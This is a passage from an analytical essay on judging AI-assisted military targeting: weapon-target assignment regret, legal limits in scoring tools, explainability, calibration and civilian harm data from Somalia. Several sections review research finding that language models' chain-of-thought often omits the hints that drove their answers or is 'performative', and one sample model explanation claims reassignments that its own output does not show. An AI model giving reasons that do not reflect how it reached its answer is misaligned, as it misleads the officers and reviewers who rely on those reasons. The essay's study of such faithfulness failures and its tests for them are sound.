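An officer in a hurry might start with the best single pairing, A on missile 1, which cuts the expected loss by 8. B would then also fire at missile 1, because that removes another 1.2, while firing at missile 2 would remove only 0.6. This leaves an expected loss of 6.8. The mistake was to use A on missile 1, which B could have handled tolerably well, when only A had a decent chance against missile 2. Naeem, Masood and colleagues (2009) wrote in *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* that most semi-automated air-defence systems of the time went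 target by target in this "greedy" way and did poorly against several targets at once.

Regret is the expected loss of the chosen assignment minus that of the best one available. Unlike regret in the everyday sense, it is fixed before the outcome is known. Sending both interceptors at missile 1 has a regret of 6.8 − 5.8 = 1.0, even if missile 2 turns out to be a dud. Assigning A to missile 2 and B to missile 1 has the lowest expected loss, so its regret is zero even if both missiles hit, which happens 12 times in 100.

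Even under the best assignment, at least one missile gets through 58 percent of the time. If a headquarters investigated every engagement in which something was hit, it would investigate more than half of the engagements in which the best assignment was used.

### Proving that no better answer exists

With two interceptors, anyone can check every possible assignment by hand. With 20 weapons and 20 targets, there are 20²⁰ assignments, or about 10²⁶. Ahuja and colleagues credit Lloyd and Witsenhausen with proving in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete, which limits what a reviewer can check.

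Scoring a proposed assignment takes only some multiplication and addition, but no known method is guaranteed to prove quickly, in every case, that no other assignment would have scored better. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that AI models proved an algebraic analogue in November 2026, but the question itself remains open. In a large engagement, a reviewer can therefore confirm the expected loss the software reported for an assignment and still be unable to tell whether the regret is zero.

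This was a practical problem for decades. Ahuja and colleagues wrote in 2003 that no exact method could solve even the case of 20 weapons and 20 targets, so nobody knew how far the rules of thumb in use fell short. They calculated lower bounds, which are losses that no assignment can get below. They got one bound by treating every shot at a target as if the best weapon for that target had fired it. In the interceptor example, this makes B as good as A, and firing one shot at each missile gives a loss of 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.3 = 3.8. The real B is worse, so no real assignment can lose less than 3.8. A reviewer who saw the hasty officer's loss of 6.8 would know, without finding the best assignment, that the regret is at most 3.0. The regret is actually 1.0, so this bound is loose, but tighter ones exist. With such bounds, Ahuja and colleagues could rule out whole groups of assignments without checking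 each one and solve cases of up to 80 weapons and 80 targets exactly.

*Solving Large‐Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch‐Price‐And‐Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) extended this to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. The method in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) took about half a second on an ordinary desktop computer for 400 weapons against 400 targets, and about three minutes for 10,000 against 10,000. A smaller case, with 7,500 weapons and 5,000 targets, took nearly twenty minutes, so size is a poor guide to difficulty. NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and an officer's problem will rarely be one of them. Given the values and probabilities, a reviewer can now calculate the regret exactly for almost any engagement an officer is likely to face.

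### Where the values and probabilities come from

If the second asset is worth 3 instead of 6, the hasty officer's choice of sending both interceptors at missile 1 becomes the best one, with an expected loss of 3.8 against 4.9 for A on 2 and B on 1. The best assignment changes when the second asset is worth about 4.6. Above that, A on 2 and B on 1 stays best until the second asset is worth 200. A staff therefore doesn't need to settle whether the asset is worth 6 or 8, but valuing it at 4 instead of 6 would change the best assignment.

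Assigning weapon A to target 1 and weapon B to target 2 isn't the best choice, whatever the second asset is worth. An evaluator doesn't need to settle what either asset was worth before faulting an officer who chose it, provided that the probabilities are right and the two shots succeed or fail independently.

A large enough change in the probabilities can also change the best assignment. If A's real chance against missile 2 is below about 0.53, both interceptors should go to missile 1. Doubt about identification can have the same effect. If there is an even chance that missile 2 is a decoy that would do no damage, its expected value falls from 6 to 3, and both interceptors should again go to missile 1. But the score reflects this doubt only if someone has entered it as a number.

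Many people supply these inputs, and most of them never meet the officer who uses the result. Naeem and colleagues designed a system that takes kill probabilities from linked libraries of threats and weapons. It combines estimates of a threat's capability and intent with the load on each weapon, using weights that users can adjust and test in simulated scenarios. Pytlak and colleagues describe software that estimates how dangerous an aircraft is from its type, its path and its distance from the defended zone. A kill probability in a library may come from test firings in good weather against a target that flew straight, so it may not hold for a missile that manoeuvres or arrives in bad weather.

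The values come from people's priorities. Giving one asset a value of 10 and another a value of 6 means that losing five of the second kind would be as bad as losing three of the first. If the first is a radar and the second is a block of flats, that is a moral judgement, and an analyst who enters the numbers makes it, intentionally or not. A commander ought to make it instead, knowing about the tipping point at 4.6.

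The multiplication in the formula also assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently of the others, an assumption Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) state openly for their own model in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*. But interceptors that share a radar may miss for the same reason. Suppose the second asset is worth 3 and the overlap is as bad as it can be, so that B always misses missile 1 when A does. A second shot at missile 1 then adds nothing, and the expected loss from sending both there rises from 3.8 to 5.0, even though the individual kill probabilities haven't changed. Sending A to 2 and B to 1 still gives 4.9. The best choice is now A on 1 and B on 2, at 4.7, which would never be best with independent shots, whatever the second asset was worth.

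### Options and aims outside the formula

Regret compares a choice only with the alternatives in the model, and in the basic model all weapons fire at once. If there is time for two rounds, the defender can fire B at missile 1 and see the result before firing A. With probability 0.6, B stops missile 1 and A can engage missile 2, leaving an expected loss of 1.8. If B fails, A should fire at missile 1, leaving an expected loss of 8.0. The expected loss for the two-round plan is therefore 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 8.0, or about 4.3. An officer who fired both interceptors at once, with the best assignment, would have a regret of zero in the basic model and about 1.5 in the two-round model.

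Pytlak and colleagues simulated the same idea on a large scale, with three rounds of firing and 200 repetitions. With 400 weapons against 400 targets, checking for kills between rounds cut the average surviving value from about 2,460 to about 1,300. About 40 targets survived with or without the checks, but those that survived with checks were worth less. With 20 weapons against 80 targets the gain was negligible, presumably because there were always plenty of untouched targets to fire at. The simulation favored the defender, since no new targets appeared after the first round and each check gave the true result.

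The basic formula also gives no reason to save ammunition, because another shot can never raise the expected loss. Pytlak and colleagues point out that nobody fires everything they have, and suggest adding a penalty for each weapon used. If only missile 1 were coming, A alone would leave an expected loss of 2.0, and adding B would cut it to 0.8. An officer who held B back would have a regret of 1.2 in the basic model. That decision would still be right if saving B reduced the expected loss from the next wave by more than 1.2.

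The aim itself can be disputed. Chen and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School and Berkeley compare three aims for a defender who fires in rounds: clearing all the threats as quickly as possible, having the best chance of clearing them all by a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible. They recommend one rule for the first two aims and a different one for the third. In the interceptor example, the best assignment also depends on the aim. With the second asset worth 3, sending both interceptors at missile 1 gives the lowest expected loss but guarantees that missile 2 gets through. If a single hit anywhere would be a catastrophe, the right choice is to send A at missile 2 and B at missile 1, which gives the best chance of stopping both, 42 percent.

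Chen and colleagues also studied a simple rule: spread fire evenly over the remaining threats, ignoring how hard each one is to stop. This rule is optimal for all three aims when the threats are identical. When the number of shots per round grows at least in proportion to the number of threats, the rule takes at most a fixed number of rounds longer than the best policy to clear them. They recommend it when the defender doesn't know how hard each threat is to stop. An officer who spreads fire evenly for that reason may be deciding well, even if software using guessed probabilities later calculates a regret for the decision.

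### Weighted scores and legal limits

Some tools add up several criteria for each pairing instead of calculating the expected loss. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describe a typical version in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*. Each pairing's score is a weighted sum of the distance to the target, the relative speed, the target's threat level and its relevance to the mission, and the software looks for the assignment with the lowest total. The weights determine how many kilometres of extra distance count as much as one point of threat. Autenrieb and Ostermann call such weights brittle and dependent on the scenario.

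Exchange rates between criteria become dangerous when one of the criteria is a legal limit. Suppose a tool scores each way of striking a launcher as 100 times the probability of destroying it, minus the minutes until the strike, minus 5 for each expected civilian death. A large bomb has a 95 percent chance of success, arrives in 5 minutes and is expected to kill four civilians, so it scores 95 − 5 − 20 = 70. A small missile has an 80 percent chance, arrives in 15 minutes and is expected to kill nobody, so it scores 80 − 15 = 65. The bomb ranks first because its speed and reliability outweigh the deaths in the score. But if a commander would judge four deaths excessive for this launcher, using the bomb is unlawful whatever its score.

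Raising the penalty to 10 for each death puts the missile ahead, 65 to 50. But if the missile needed 35 minutes, its score would drop to 45 and the bomb would score higher again. As long as deaths are one term in a sum, some combination of the other terms can outweigh them. An officer can't tell from the totals alone when this has happened.

The remedy is to remove unlawful options before scoring begins, using a rule that programmers call a hard constraint. Autenrieb and Ostermann explain that the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching problems, can only approximate such constraints through weights, whereas mixed-integer programming can enforce them. A ban on striking a particular hospital is easy to write as a constraint, but proportionality isn't, because a commander has to judge it for each attack. The software can at most set aside doubtful pairings and show the expected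 deaths separately from the score.

Pytlak and colleagues found that the method of Bertsimas and Paskov was the fastest of those they compared, but that adding constraints to it was far more complicated than adding them to a somewhat slower method. A force that chose its software for speed could end up with a tool that makes limits harder to add.

### A language model in place of the weights

Autenrieb and Ostermann tried to avoid using weights by having a language model, GPT-4o-mini, make the assignments. They ran one two-dimensional simulation with three defended assets, ten interceptors already in flight and ten incoming targets that did not manoeuvre. At each update, a program sent the model the distances, closing speeds, times to impact, threat levels, asset priorities and previous assignment, and prompted it to list one target for each interceptor. The program checked the format of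 the answer, repeated the query if the answer was malformed, and switched to a classical solver after repeated errors. Each query took one to two seconds. The interceptors had stopped all ten targets by 290 seconds, before any reached a protected zone.

Classical algorithms did about as well as the language model, and Autenrieb and Ostermann conclude that the model matched the algorithms' decision quality in this case. The test is too easy to support much of a conclusion, because there was an interceptor for every target and no target took evasive action. When every method stops every target, nobody can tell which one chose better. The model was also given a first assignment, made either by the Hungarian algorithm or at random, and the prompt told it to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly advantageous. After a Hungarian start, a program that copied its input might have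 done just as well.

They also credit the approach with better interpretability, but their own example gives reason for doubt. They print a sample answer with a short explanation, apparently as an illustration and not a record from the simulation. According to the explanation, interceptors 4 and 8 have new targets, but the list of assignments is identical to the previous one.

Using a language model still involves trade-offs. The prompt includes instructions to prefer short distances and high closing speeds and to put important assets first, so something still determines how much an asset's importance counts relative to distance. A reviewer can look up that relative weight in a weighted sum, but would have to infer it from many of a language model's answers.

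A better test would use hundreds of scenarios, with too few interceptors in many of them and random starting assignments. It would calculate the regret of every answer by comparing it with the best assignment under an agreed formula, which the exact solvers can find quickly. GPT-4o-mini was a small model from 2024, so newer models might do much better. Still, there seems to be little reason to use a language model for this part of the job when a solver can find the best assignment for 400 targets in half a second. A language model might be more useful earlier, for instance in flagging a report that the second asset's staff have left, so that someone can reconsider the 6.

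### Agreement with the model and agreement with the world

A score measures only how well a decision agrees with a model, so in the drilling rig case, even a strike with a regret of zero would have hit the rig.

The objection is stronger when an armed force grades its officers by regret. Kill probabilities and flight times are easy to put into a formula, but an officer's sense that something in the picture looks odd is not. An officer who holds fire because of that unease will have a high regret score. If promotion depended on low regret, officers would soon learn to agree with the software, and their scores would improve even if their decisions did not.

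Defenders of the method can reply that unaided judgement also depends on values and probabilities, even though nobody has written them down. An officer who sends both interceptors at missile 1 may believe that the second asset is worth less than 4.6, that A is unlikely to stop missile 2, or that missile 2 is a decoy. A regret of 1.0 gives a reviewer reason to ask the officer which it was. If the officer had a good reason that the model left out, the model needs correcting.

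A written formula can also be shown to be wrong. In Autenrieb and Ostermann's weighted sum, a target's threat level is the same whichever interceptor is assigned to it. When ten interceptors each take a different one of ten targets, as in their own case, the threat levels add the same amount to the total for every possible assignment, and so do the scores for mission relevance. Neither can therefore affect which assignment is chosen, however large its weight. Anyone with the formula can work this out, but a commander who saw only the ranked results might still believe that the software was putting the most dangerous targets first.

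Firing records can test the probabilities. If A stops only 16 of the next 40 missiles like missile 2, its success rate is 40 percent, not 70. At that rate, assigning A to missile 2 and B to missile 1 has an expected loss of 7.6, and assigning both to missile 1 would have been better. The earlier recommendation was mistaken, but an officer who relied on a well-supported estimate of 70 percent at the time was not at fault.

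People can't use firing records to check whether an asset was worth 6. They can only argue about its value, and they need to do so before the engagement, because afterwards anyone who wants to defend sending both interceptors at missile 1 can say that the second asset was really worth 4. The reply to the objection therefore holds only if someone recorded the inputs at the time and lets others see them. An officer who sees only "A on 2, B on 1" and a score of 5.8 can't dispute the 6 or the 0.7.

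## Judging the decision by whether its reasons could be checked

An officer who can see the 6 and the 0.7 behind a recommended assignment can dispute either number. Under the checkability standard, a decision is good only if the officer or a later reviewer could examine reasons like these, regardless of how the strike turned out.

### Right for the wrong reason

Suppose a vision model labels any truck with a raised mast as a launcher. In one sector, every such truck in the first month happens to be a launcher, and officers approve twelve strikes on them. In the second month, villagers start drilling wells, and the officers approve a thirteenth strike in the same way, this time on a drilling rig. If the thirteenth decision was poor because nobody could discover what the label depended on, the first twelve were poor too. Those strikes hit launchers only because there were no drilling rigs in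 the sector yet. If the model's label had come with an explanation that it depended on the mast, someone could have asked in the first month what else has one.

William Boothby, a former deputy director of Royal Air Force legal services, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a system may give acceptable answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and that the same logic may later produce a disastrous answer. Pfaff similarly argues in *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) that a successful plan may rest on a spurious correlation.

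Boothby also argues that an opaque system's mistakes can be harder to learn from. Human decision-makers make mistakes too, and probably more often as war speeds up, but others can usually work out what a person got wrong. With an opaque system, this may take too long or be impossible. The unit with the twelve lucky strikes learns to trust the label, and if the thirteenth strike goes wrong, the unit may learn nothing useful from the failure.

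The standard requires only that someone could have checked the reasons, so an officer who ignores an excellent explanation on the screen meets it but may well fail the legal standard.

### What the officer needs and what the reviewer needs

The Australian officer at 02:47 had ninety seconds, whereas an investigator may have months. The officer needs a way to spot a bad recommendation, but doesn't need to know how a neural network works. That could be a line stating what the label depends on, how old the image is and what else the object might be. The investigator needs the exact inputs, the model's version and settings, and a copy of what the screen displayed. If these were kept, engineers can rerun the case and change one input at a time.

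In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, distinguishes three sources of opacity. Someone may be keeping the system's workings secret, the user may lack the technical knowledge to follow them, or the computation may be too unlike human thought for anyone to follow. An investigator can get a clearance to deal with secrecy and hire engineers to supply the technical knowledge, but an officer on a night shift can do neither. The third source remains for both, because a network's millions of operations don't correspond to steps that a person could recognise as an argument.

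*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece, Cerutti and colleagues, 2019) considers soldiers in a dense city who have poor connections and little technical training, and who use sensors belonging to partners they barely know. The paper recommends layered explanations. For the truck, the top layer might read "launcher, because of raised mast; image 40 minutes old". The image and other evidence would be one click down, and the test records would be below that.

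They also want "tellability", the ability of users to give the system facts it lacks. An officer who reads "raised mast" and knows about the wells could enter this, and the system could take it into account for the next truck. But if the officer is mistaken, the system may later return the mistake as though it were an independent finding.

### Five ways to explain one label

A simple model shows what each kind of explanation offers. It starts every vehicle at −2.0 points, because most vehicles aren't launchers. It adds 3.0 for a raised mast, 0.8 for a truck of the right length and 0.4 if there was a launch nearby in the past week. The truck by the farm meets all three conditions, so its total s is 2.2. The model converts this total into the probability that the truck is a launcher with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), which gives 0.90.

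An explanation that gives sources and dates would identify the drone, the time of the image and the origin of the launch report. It could reveal that the image is out of date, or that two apparently separate reports came from one observer. It would not show how much each item counted toward the recommendation. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) want every recommendation to carry a justification that users can trace to the data. For a future prototype, they propose measuring the share of recommendations that have a complete chain of evidence. That is a sensible test of record-keeping, but the drilling rig case would pass it, since the image was genuine and the chain back to it could be complete.

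An explanation by features would show that the mast contributed 3.0 points, most of the evidence for "launcher". Nobody can read such points directly from a neural network, so other software has to estimate them, often as a heatmap that colours the influential parts of an image. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) recounts an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a heatmap of the evidence that an animal in a photograph was a Siberian husky looked remarkably similar to a heatmap of the evidence that it was a transverse flute. A bright patch over the truck's mast would likewise show which part of the image influenced the model, but not why that part counted as evidence for a launcher.

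A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would reverse the output. Removing the mast lowers the total to −0.8 and the probability to 31 percent, while removing the nearby launch lowers the probability only to 86 percent. An officer with time for one check should therefore recheck the mast. This may be the most useful explanation when time is short, although real models often have many possible reversals, and some, such as a slight change to a few pixels, would be meaningless to an officer.

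The system could also list the alternatives it ranked lower. If the screen showed "drilling rig, 6 percent", the officer would at least be aware of that possibility. If the developers never gave the model a category for drilling rigs, the list would leave the rig out, and a reviewer could notice that it was missing. For a weapon-target pairing, the comparison can be exact, because a solver can calculate that the next-best use of both interceptors has an expected loss of 6.8, compared with 5.8 for the recommended use.

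The last kind is the confidence figure itself, 0.90. It takes the least time to read, but contains nothing about masts.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if its reader finds it convincing. It is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output, the sense used in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026). The points in the simple model are a faithful explanation because they are the computation. For a large network, a second program usually has to approximate the network's computation, and the approximation can be poor. An officer looking at the screen can judge only whether the explanation is plausible, and "raised mast" is plausible even if the output depended on the dusk light.

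Language models make this problem worse because they write so well. Many produce a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning written before the answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached the answer, but *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that it often isn't one. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints to an answer in the prompt, and the models frequently gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning.

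The same thing could happen in a military setting. An analyst's note in the file might read "probable launcher", and the language model might also answer "launcher", citing the mast as its reason. The officer would then seem to have two opinions that support each other, but the model may have copied the analyst's conclusion and added a better argument for it.

Boppana and colleagues (2026), whom *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites, found that a chain of thought can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps producing reasoning long after its answer is fixed. Five careful paragraphs on the arguments for and against a strike therefore do not prove that those arguments affected the recommendation.

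*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* describes three probes that Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023 to test whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning. The first has the model answer without reasoning, to see whether the answer changes. The second inserts a mistake into the reasoning, which should affect the answer if the model relies on that reasoning. The third rewords the reasoning while keeping its meaning, which should leave the answer unchanged. In summarising the results, one of the two 2026 papers describes larger models' reasoning as generally more faithful, while the other describes its faithfulness as especially doubtful. An armed force that switches to a larger model should therefore not assume that the model's stated reasons are more faithful.

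*Position* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers change the factors described as decisive in the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes accordingly. For the truck, an evaluator would remove the mast from the description. If the answer is still "launcher", the mast wasn't decisive. Software could run this test before the recommendation reaches the officer. But the test covers only the factors the model listed, so detecting the influence of the analyst's note would take a separate run without the note. *Position* also suggests using such comparisons in training to make stated reasoning more faithful.

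*Legibility is Not Interpretability* reviews studies which found that a model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it. If so, a calculation of whether a convoy could have reached the farm by dusk may deserve more trust than a paragraph justifying a label that the model could have produced without reasoning.

Even an unfaithful explanation can help with the decision at hand. If the explanation lists a raised mast and a launch three kilometres away on Tuesday, the officer can check both, and both are evidence about the truck even if the system based its label on something else. But the officer can't use an unfaithful explanation to predict how the system will label the next truck.

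### What a confidence figure is worth

A confidence figure does not include reasons, but evaluators can compare such figures with whether past claims turned out to be right. For each past claim known to be right or wrong, they subtract 1 if it was right or 0 if it was wrong from the stated probability, then square the result. The average of these squares is the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting in which a lower score is better.

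Suppose a system makes ten claims and seven are right. If it states a confidence of 0.9 each time, each correct claim adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, for a total of 2.5 and a score of 0.25. If it states 0.7 each time, each correct claim adds 0.09 and each wrong one adds 0.49, for a total of 2.1 and a score of 0.21. The claims are equally accurate in both cases, but the second score is lower because a confidence of 0.7 matches the share of claims that are right.

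More generally, if a system always states the probability q and is right in a share r of cases, its score is

(q − r)² + r(1 − r)

The first term is the penalty for poor calibration, here 0.2² = 0.04. It disappears when q equals r, so a supplier can't improve the score by exaggerating. The second term, 0.21, remains even if the supplier reports an honest figure.

A system that assigns 0.7 to every claim may be perfectly calibrated and still give an officer no idea which claims to check again. Suppose another system makes 100 claims. It assigns 0.9 to 50 of them, of which 45 are right, and 0.5 to the other 50, of which 25 are right. Like the first system, it is perfectly calibrated and right 70 times in 100, but its score is 0.17 because it separates the stronger claims from the weaker ones. An officer could act on the 0.9 group and send the other group back for more evidence.

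Small samples can mislead evaluators. A system that is right 85 percent of the time has about a one in ten chance of getting at least 90 of 100 claims right, which would make a stated confidence of 0.9 look accurate. Averages can also mislead them. Suppose a system makes 200 claims with a stated confidence of 0.9, and gets 98 of 100 right in open country and 82 of 100 right near farms. Its overall accuracy is exactly 90 percent, but near farms it is wrong 18 percent of the time, nearly twice the 10 percent its stated confidence implies.

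Wood makes the same point about a rifle in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, another article from 2024. A rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory may jam often in a sandy desert, though less often if a trained marine keeps it clean. Wood concludes that a system's reliability can only be judged for a given task and a given user.

When a system labels a truck, someone may eventually find out whether the label was right. Forecasts of an enemy's intentions are harder to score, and Pfaff points out that people may still disagree after the event about whether such a forecast was right. A planning tool's estimate of an "80 percent chance of success" may never be properly tested, because commanders carry out few plans and the circumstances differ each time.

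### Wood's doubts about explainability

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood argues that explanations are valuable in design, mainly for the engineers who build a system or troubleshoot it after a fault, but matter far less to the people who use it in combat. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI or only simple programs, so there is little to explain. Users need predictability instead. A soldier who knows when a weapon works and when it doesn't can use it responsibly without knowing why.

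Wood compares an opaque system to an assault dog, whose handler can't inspect its reasons but predicts its behaviour better than an animal psychologist could. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by the family dog and doubts that a written guide would teach a stranger to do the same. Armed forces should therefore train "handlers" who know one particular system well, ideally from its training onwards.

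Explanations might even do harm. Brief ones leave out subtle factors that matter, and users in combat don't have time for full ones. If every system provides explanations, commanders may assume that anyone with general training can use any system. Wood fears that explainability will become a "check box" that lets an armed force deploy a system whose behavior nobody on hand can predict.

Wood's main historical example is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down after the crew mistook it for a fighter, killing 290 people. Wood attributes the shootdown to poor teamwork between people and machines, not to an opaque computer. But the example supports Wood less than it first seems to, because the diagnosis Wood quotes includes a poor interface between the crew and the system. A display that clearly showed what each reading referred to and how old it was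 would have been a simple form of explanation.

The argument applies only in part to an AI-DSS, because it is mostly about autonomous weapons and assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems to miss a target rather than hit a civilian. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from those onto which a person offloads it. A missile with strict limits on where and what it may attack can carry out a decision its user has already made, and a dog's handler normally knows whom the dog is chasing and why. A list of suspected fighters comes before the decision, and Wood and colleagues warn that such lists may let people offload that choice.

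### The view that law and accountability require reasons

Sullivan holds that commanders need to know a system's reasons to comply with three rules of humanitarian law. Under the rule of distinction, a commander may have to determine honestly whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, and can hardly do so without knowing the facts. Under proportionality, a commander who can't see how a system weighed civilian harm against military advantage loses control of that judgement. Under the duty of precaution, it is difficult to verify a target without knowing what information led to its selection.

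Human Rights Watch goes further and calls on states to require explainability and traceability in all military AI systems. Wood's point about simple systems is a fair objection to including all systems, but it doesn't apply to a score built from months of phone records.

Governments seem to be moving away from explainability. According to Sullivan, NATO's first AI strategy made it a core principle, but the revised strategy set no goals for achieving it. The US-led 2023 political declaration on military AI doesn't mention explainability and asks only for transparent and auditable methods, data and documentation. Sullivan suggests that one cause is the belief that more accurate models are harder to explain.

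If that belief is true, insisting on reasons could lead to more deaths. But explanations could also help reviewers catch errors. Suppose an opaque system gets 4 nominations out of 100 wrong and an explainable one gets 6 wrong. If reviewers can use the explanations to catch half of the explainable system's errors, only 3 wrong nominations get through, compared with 4 from the opaque system. Whether explanations help real users that much needs to be tested in experiments.

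### Can a test record stand in for reasons?

Both sides want predictable systems, and both can accept that engineers need explanations. They disagree about what justifies acting on a single recommendation. Wood would let a trained handler act on it because the system has proved reliable at that task when that handler uses it. Sullivan would object that the law requires a judgment about the particular target, and that a commander can't learn what the evidence against that target is from the system's success with others.

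Wood's position fits common sense, since a doctor can rely on a blood test without knowing its chemistry, and 95 correct results in 100 are a good reason to believe the next one. But suppose an officer knows that 95 of the 100 men in a compound are fighters and can't tell which. Few people would accept that figure alone as grounds for killing any particular man. Now suppose a system flags one man in a city, and 95 in 100 of the people it flags are fighters. The flag is better evidence than the compound figure in one respect, because it depends on facts about this man. But the officer doesn't know those facts, so he or she can't notice that one is false or has an innocent cause, such as a family fleeing its home.

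The test record also has to be the one that applies to the case. For the 200 claims above, an officer beside a farm needs the 82 percent figure rather than the 90 percent one. To choose the right figure, someone has to know which features of a case make the system fail, and a good explanation could reveal them. A test record can therefore replace reasons only if there are grounds to think that the case resembles those in the test.

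Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set higher thresholds for more dangerous uses. Commanders could then assume that a system their state issues is lawful to use within its stated limits. But Boothby also says that testers must list every factor that can make a system fail and test for each one. The ICRC warns that machine learning creates kinds of error that testers cannot anticipate, which would make a complete list impossible. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* urges ethicists to help design rigorous tests. It also predicts that many designs based on machine learning will fail them, and that industry and armed forces may then press for lower requirements.

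A handler's experience could fill some of the gaps in the tests, but only if the handler finds out whether the dog or system was right. A dog's handler soon does, but an officer who approves a name from a list may never learn whether the person was a fighter. The supplier may also replace the model before the officer has learned how it behaves. Wood's answer is therefore weakest for target nomination.

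The ICRC suggests designing systems so that users can check an output against another source, which would avoid part of the dispute. If an observer on the ground confirms that the truck carries rockets, the officer has a reason for the strike even if nobody can explain the system's label. The ICRC thinks relying on a single output is unlikely to meet the duty to assess all available information.

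How far a test record can replace checking the reasons also depends on the job. An incoming missile has a measurable speed and heading, testers can simulate thousands of them, and the crew has seconds to respond, so tested reliability may be all that anyone can reasonably expect. When the system puts a person on a target list, there is usually more time and there should be evidence about that person, so acting without seeing it is much harder to defend. When the system recommends a course of action, there may be no useful test record, so the commander has to rely on the stated reasons and the staff's own knowledge. If a language model drafted the plan, the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced it.

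## Judging the decisions by their results across many strikes

Evaluators can use the results of many strikes to test a way of making decisions, even when nobody can explain the system's recommendations. These results reflect the combined performance of the system and its users, because an officer who catches the software's errors improves the results as much as better software would.

The outcome of a single strike is weak evidence of how good a unit's decisions are. Suppose one unit hits a wrong target in 0.5 percent of its strikes and another in 1 percent. After 100 strikes, the better unit has about a 61 percent chance of having made no errors, and the worse unit has about a 37 percent chance. After 1,000 strikes, the expected numbers of errors are five and ten, and the better unit has only about a 3 percent chance of making ten or more. Hospitals similarly compare surgeons by their patients'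 death rates over many operations, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. Evaluators of strikes have to adjust for where a unit fights, since a unit in a city will probably harm more civilians than one in a desert, whatever software it uses.

### What case-by-case review misses

Suppose each record on a target list has a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong. An officer who approves any one record has good grounds, and a reviewer who reopens the file will almost always agree. But if the list has 1,000 records and the errors are independent, the expected number of wrong records is five, and the chance that every record is right is only 0.7 percent (0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). A reviewer who checks 20 records at random has only about a one in ten chance of finding an error.

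According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. A hypothetical error rate of 0.5 percent would mean about 68 strikes on wrong targets in that campaign.

The 99.3 percent chance of at least one error assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that the 1,000 records come from 50 sources, 20 from each, and that each source is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The expected number of errors is still five, but the chance of at least one falls to 22 percent. Most lists would contain no errors, and the rest would contain at least 20. Old data can cause clusters like this, and outdated intelligence reportedly led to the Minab school strike (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). A good record over a few months is therefore less reassuring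 than the number of strikes suggests, because a bad source may not have been used yet.

Judging decisions by their results also requires finding out what each strike did. DeCamp (2026) notes in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. Livingstone cites a Politico report that Hegseth cut US Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. A force that puts less effort into looking for civilian harm will record less of it, so the recorded harm could fall even if the actual harm rose.

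### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's investigation of Somalia relies on monitoring by Airwars, an outside group that has tracked alleged US strikes in the country since 2007. The Intercept also published the investigation in November 2026 as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Maven reached Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The investigation compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row divides deaths by strikes.

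| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but does not claim that Maven caused the increase. Shabibi names other factors, and adds that the Pentagon so rarely discloses which strikes used AI that establishing AI's role across enough cases "is nigh impossible".

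The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people.

Even the higher average could be chance. One in 7 of 64 strikes is about 9, and slightly more than 1 in 5 of 153 is about 32. If the true rate had been the same in both periods, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in four. Deaths per strike vary even more by chance, because a few strikes can account for most of the total. The Pentagon has acknowledged that two US strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, Airwars reported in *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). If a single strike in Somalia before December 2017 had killed ten more people, the earlier average would have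 been 0.55, higher than the later one.

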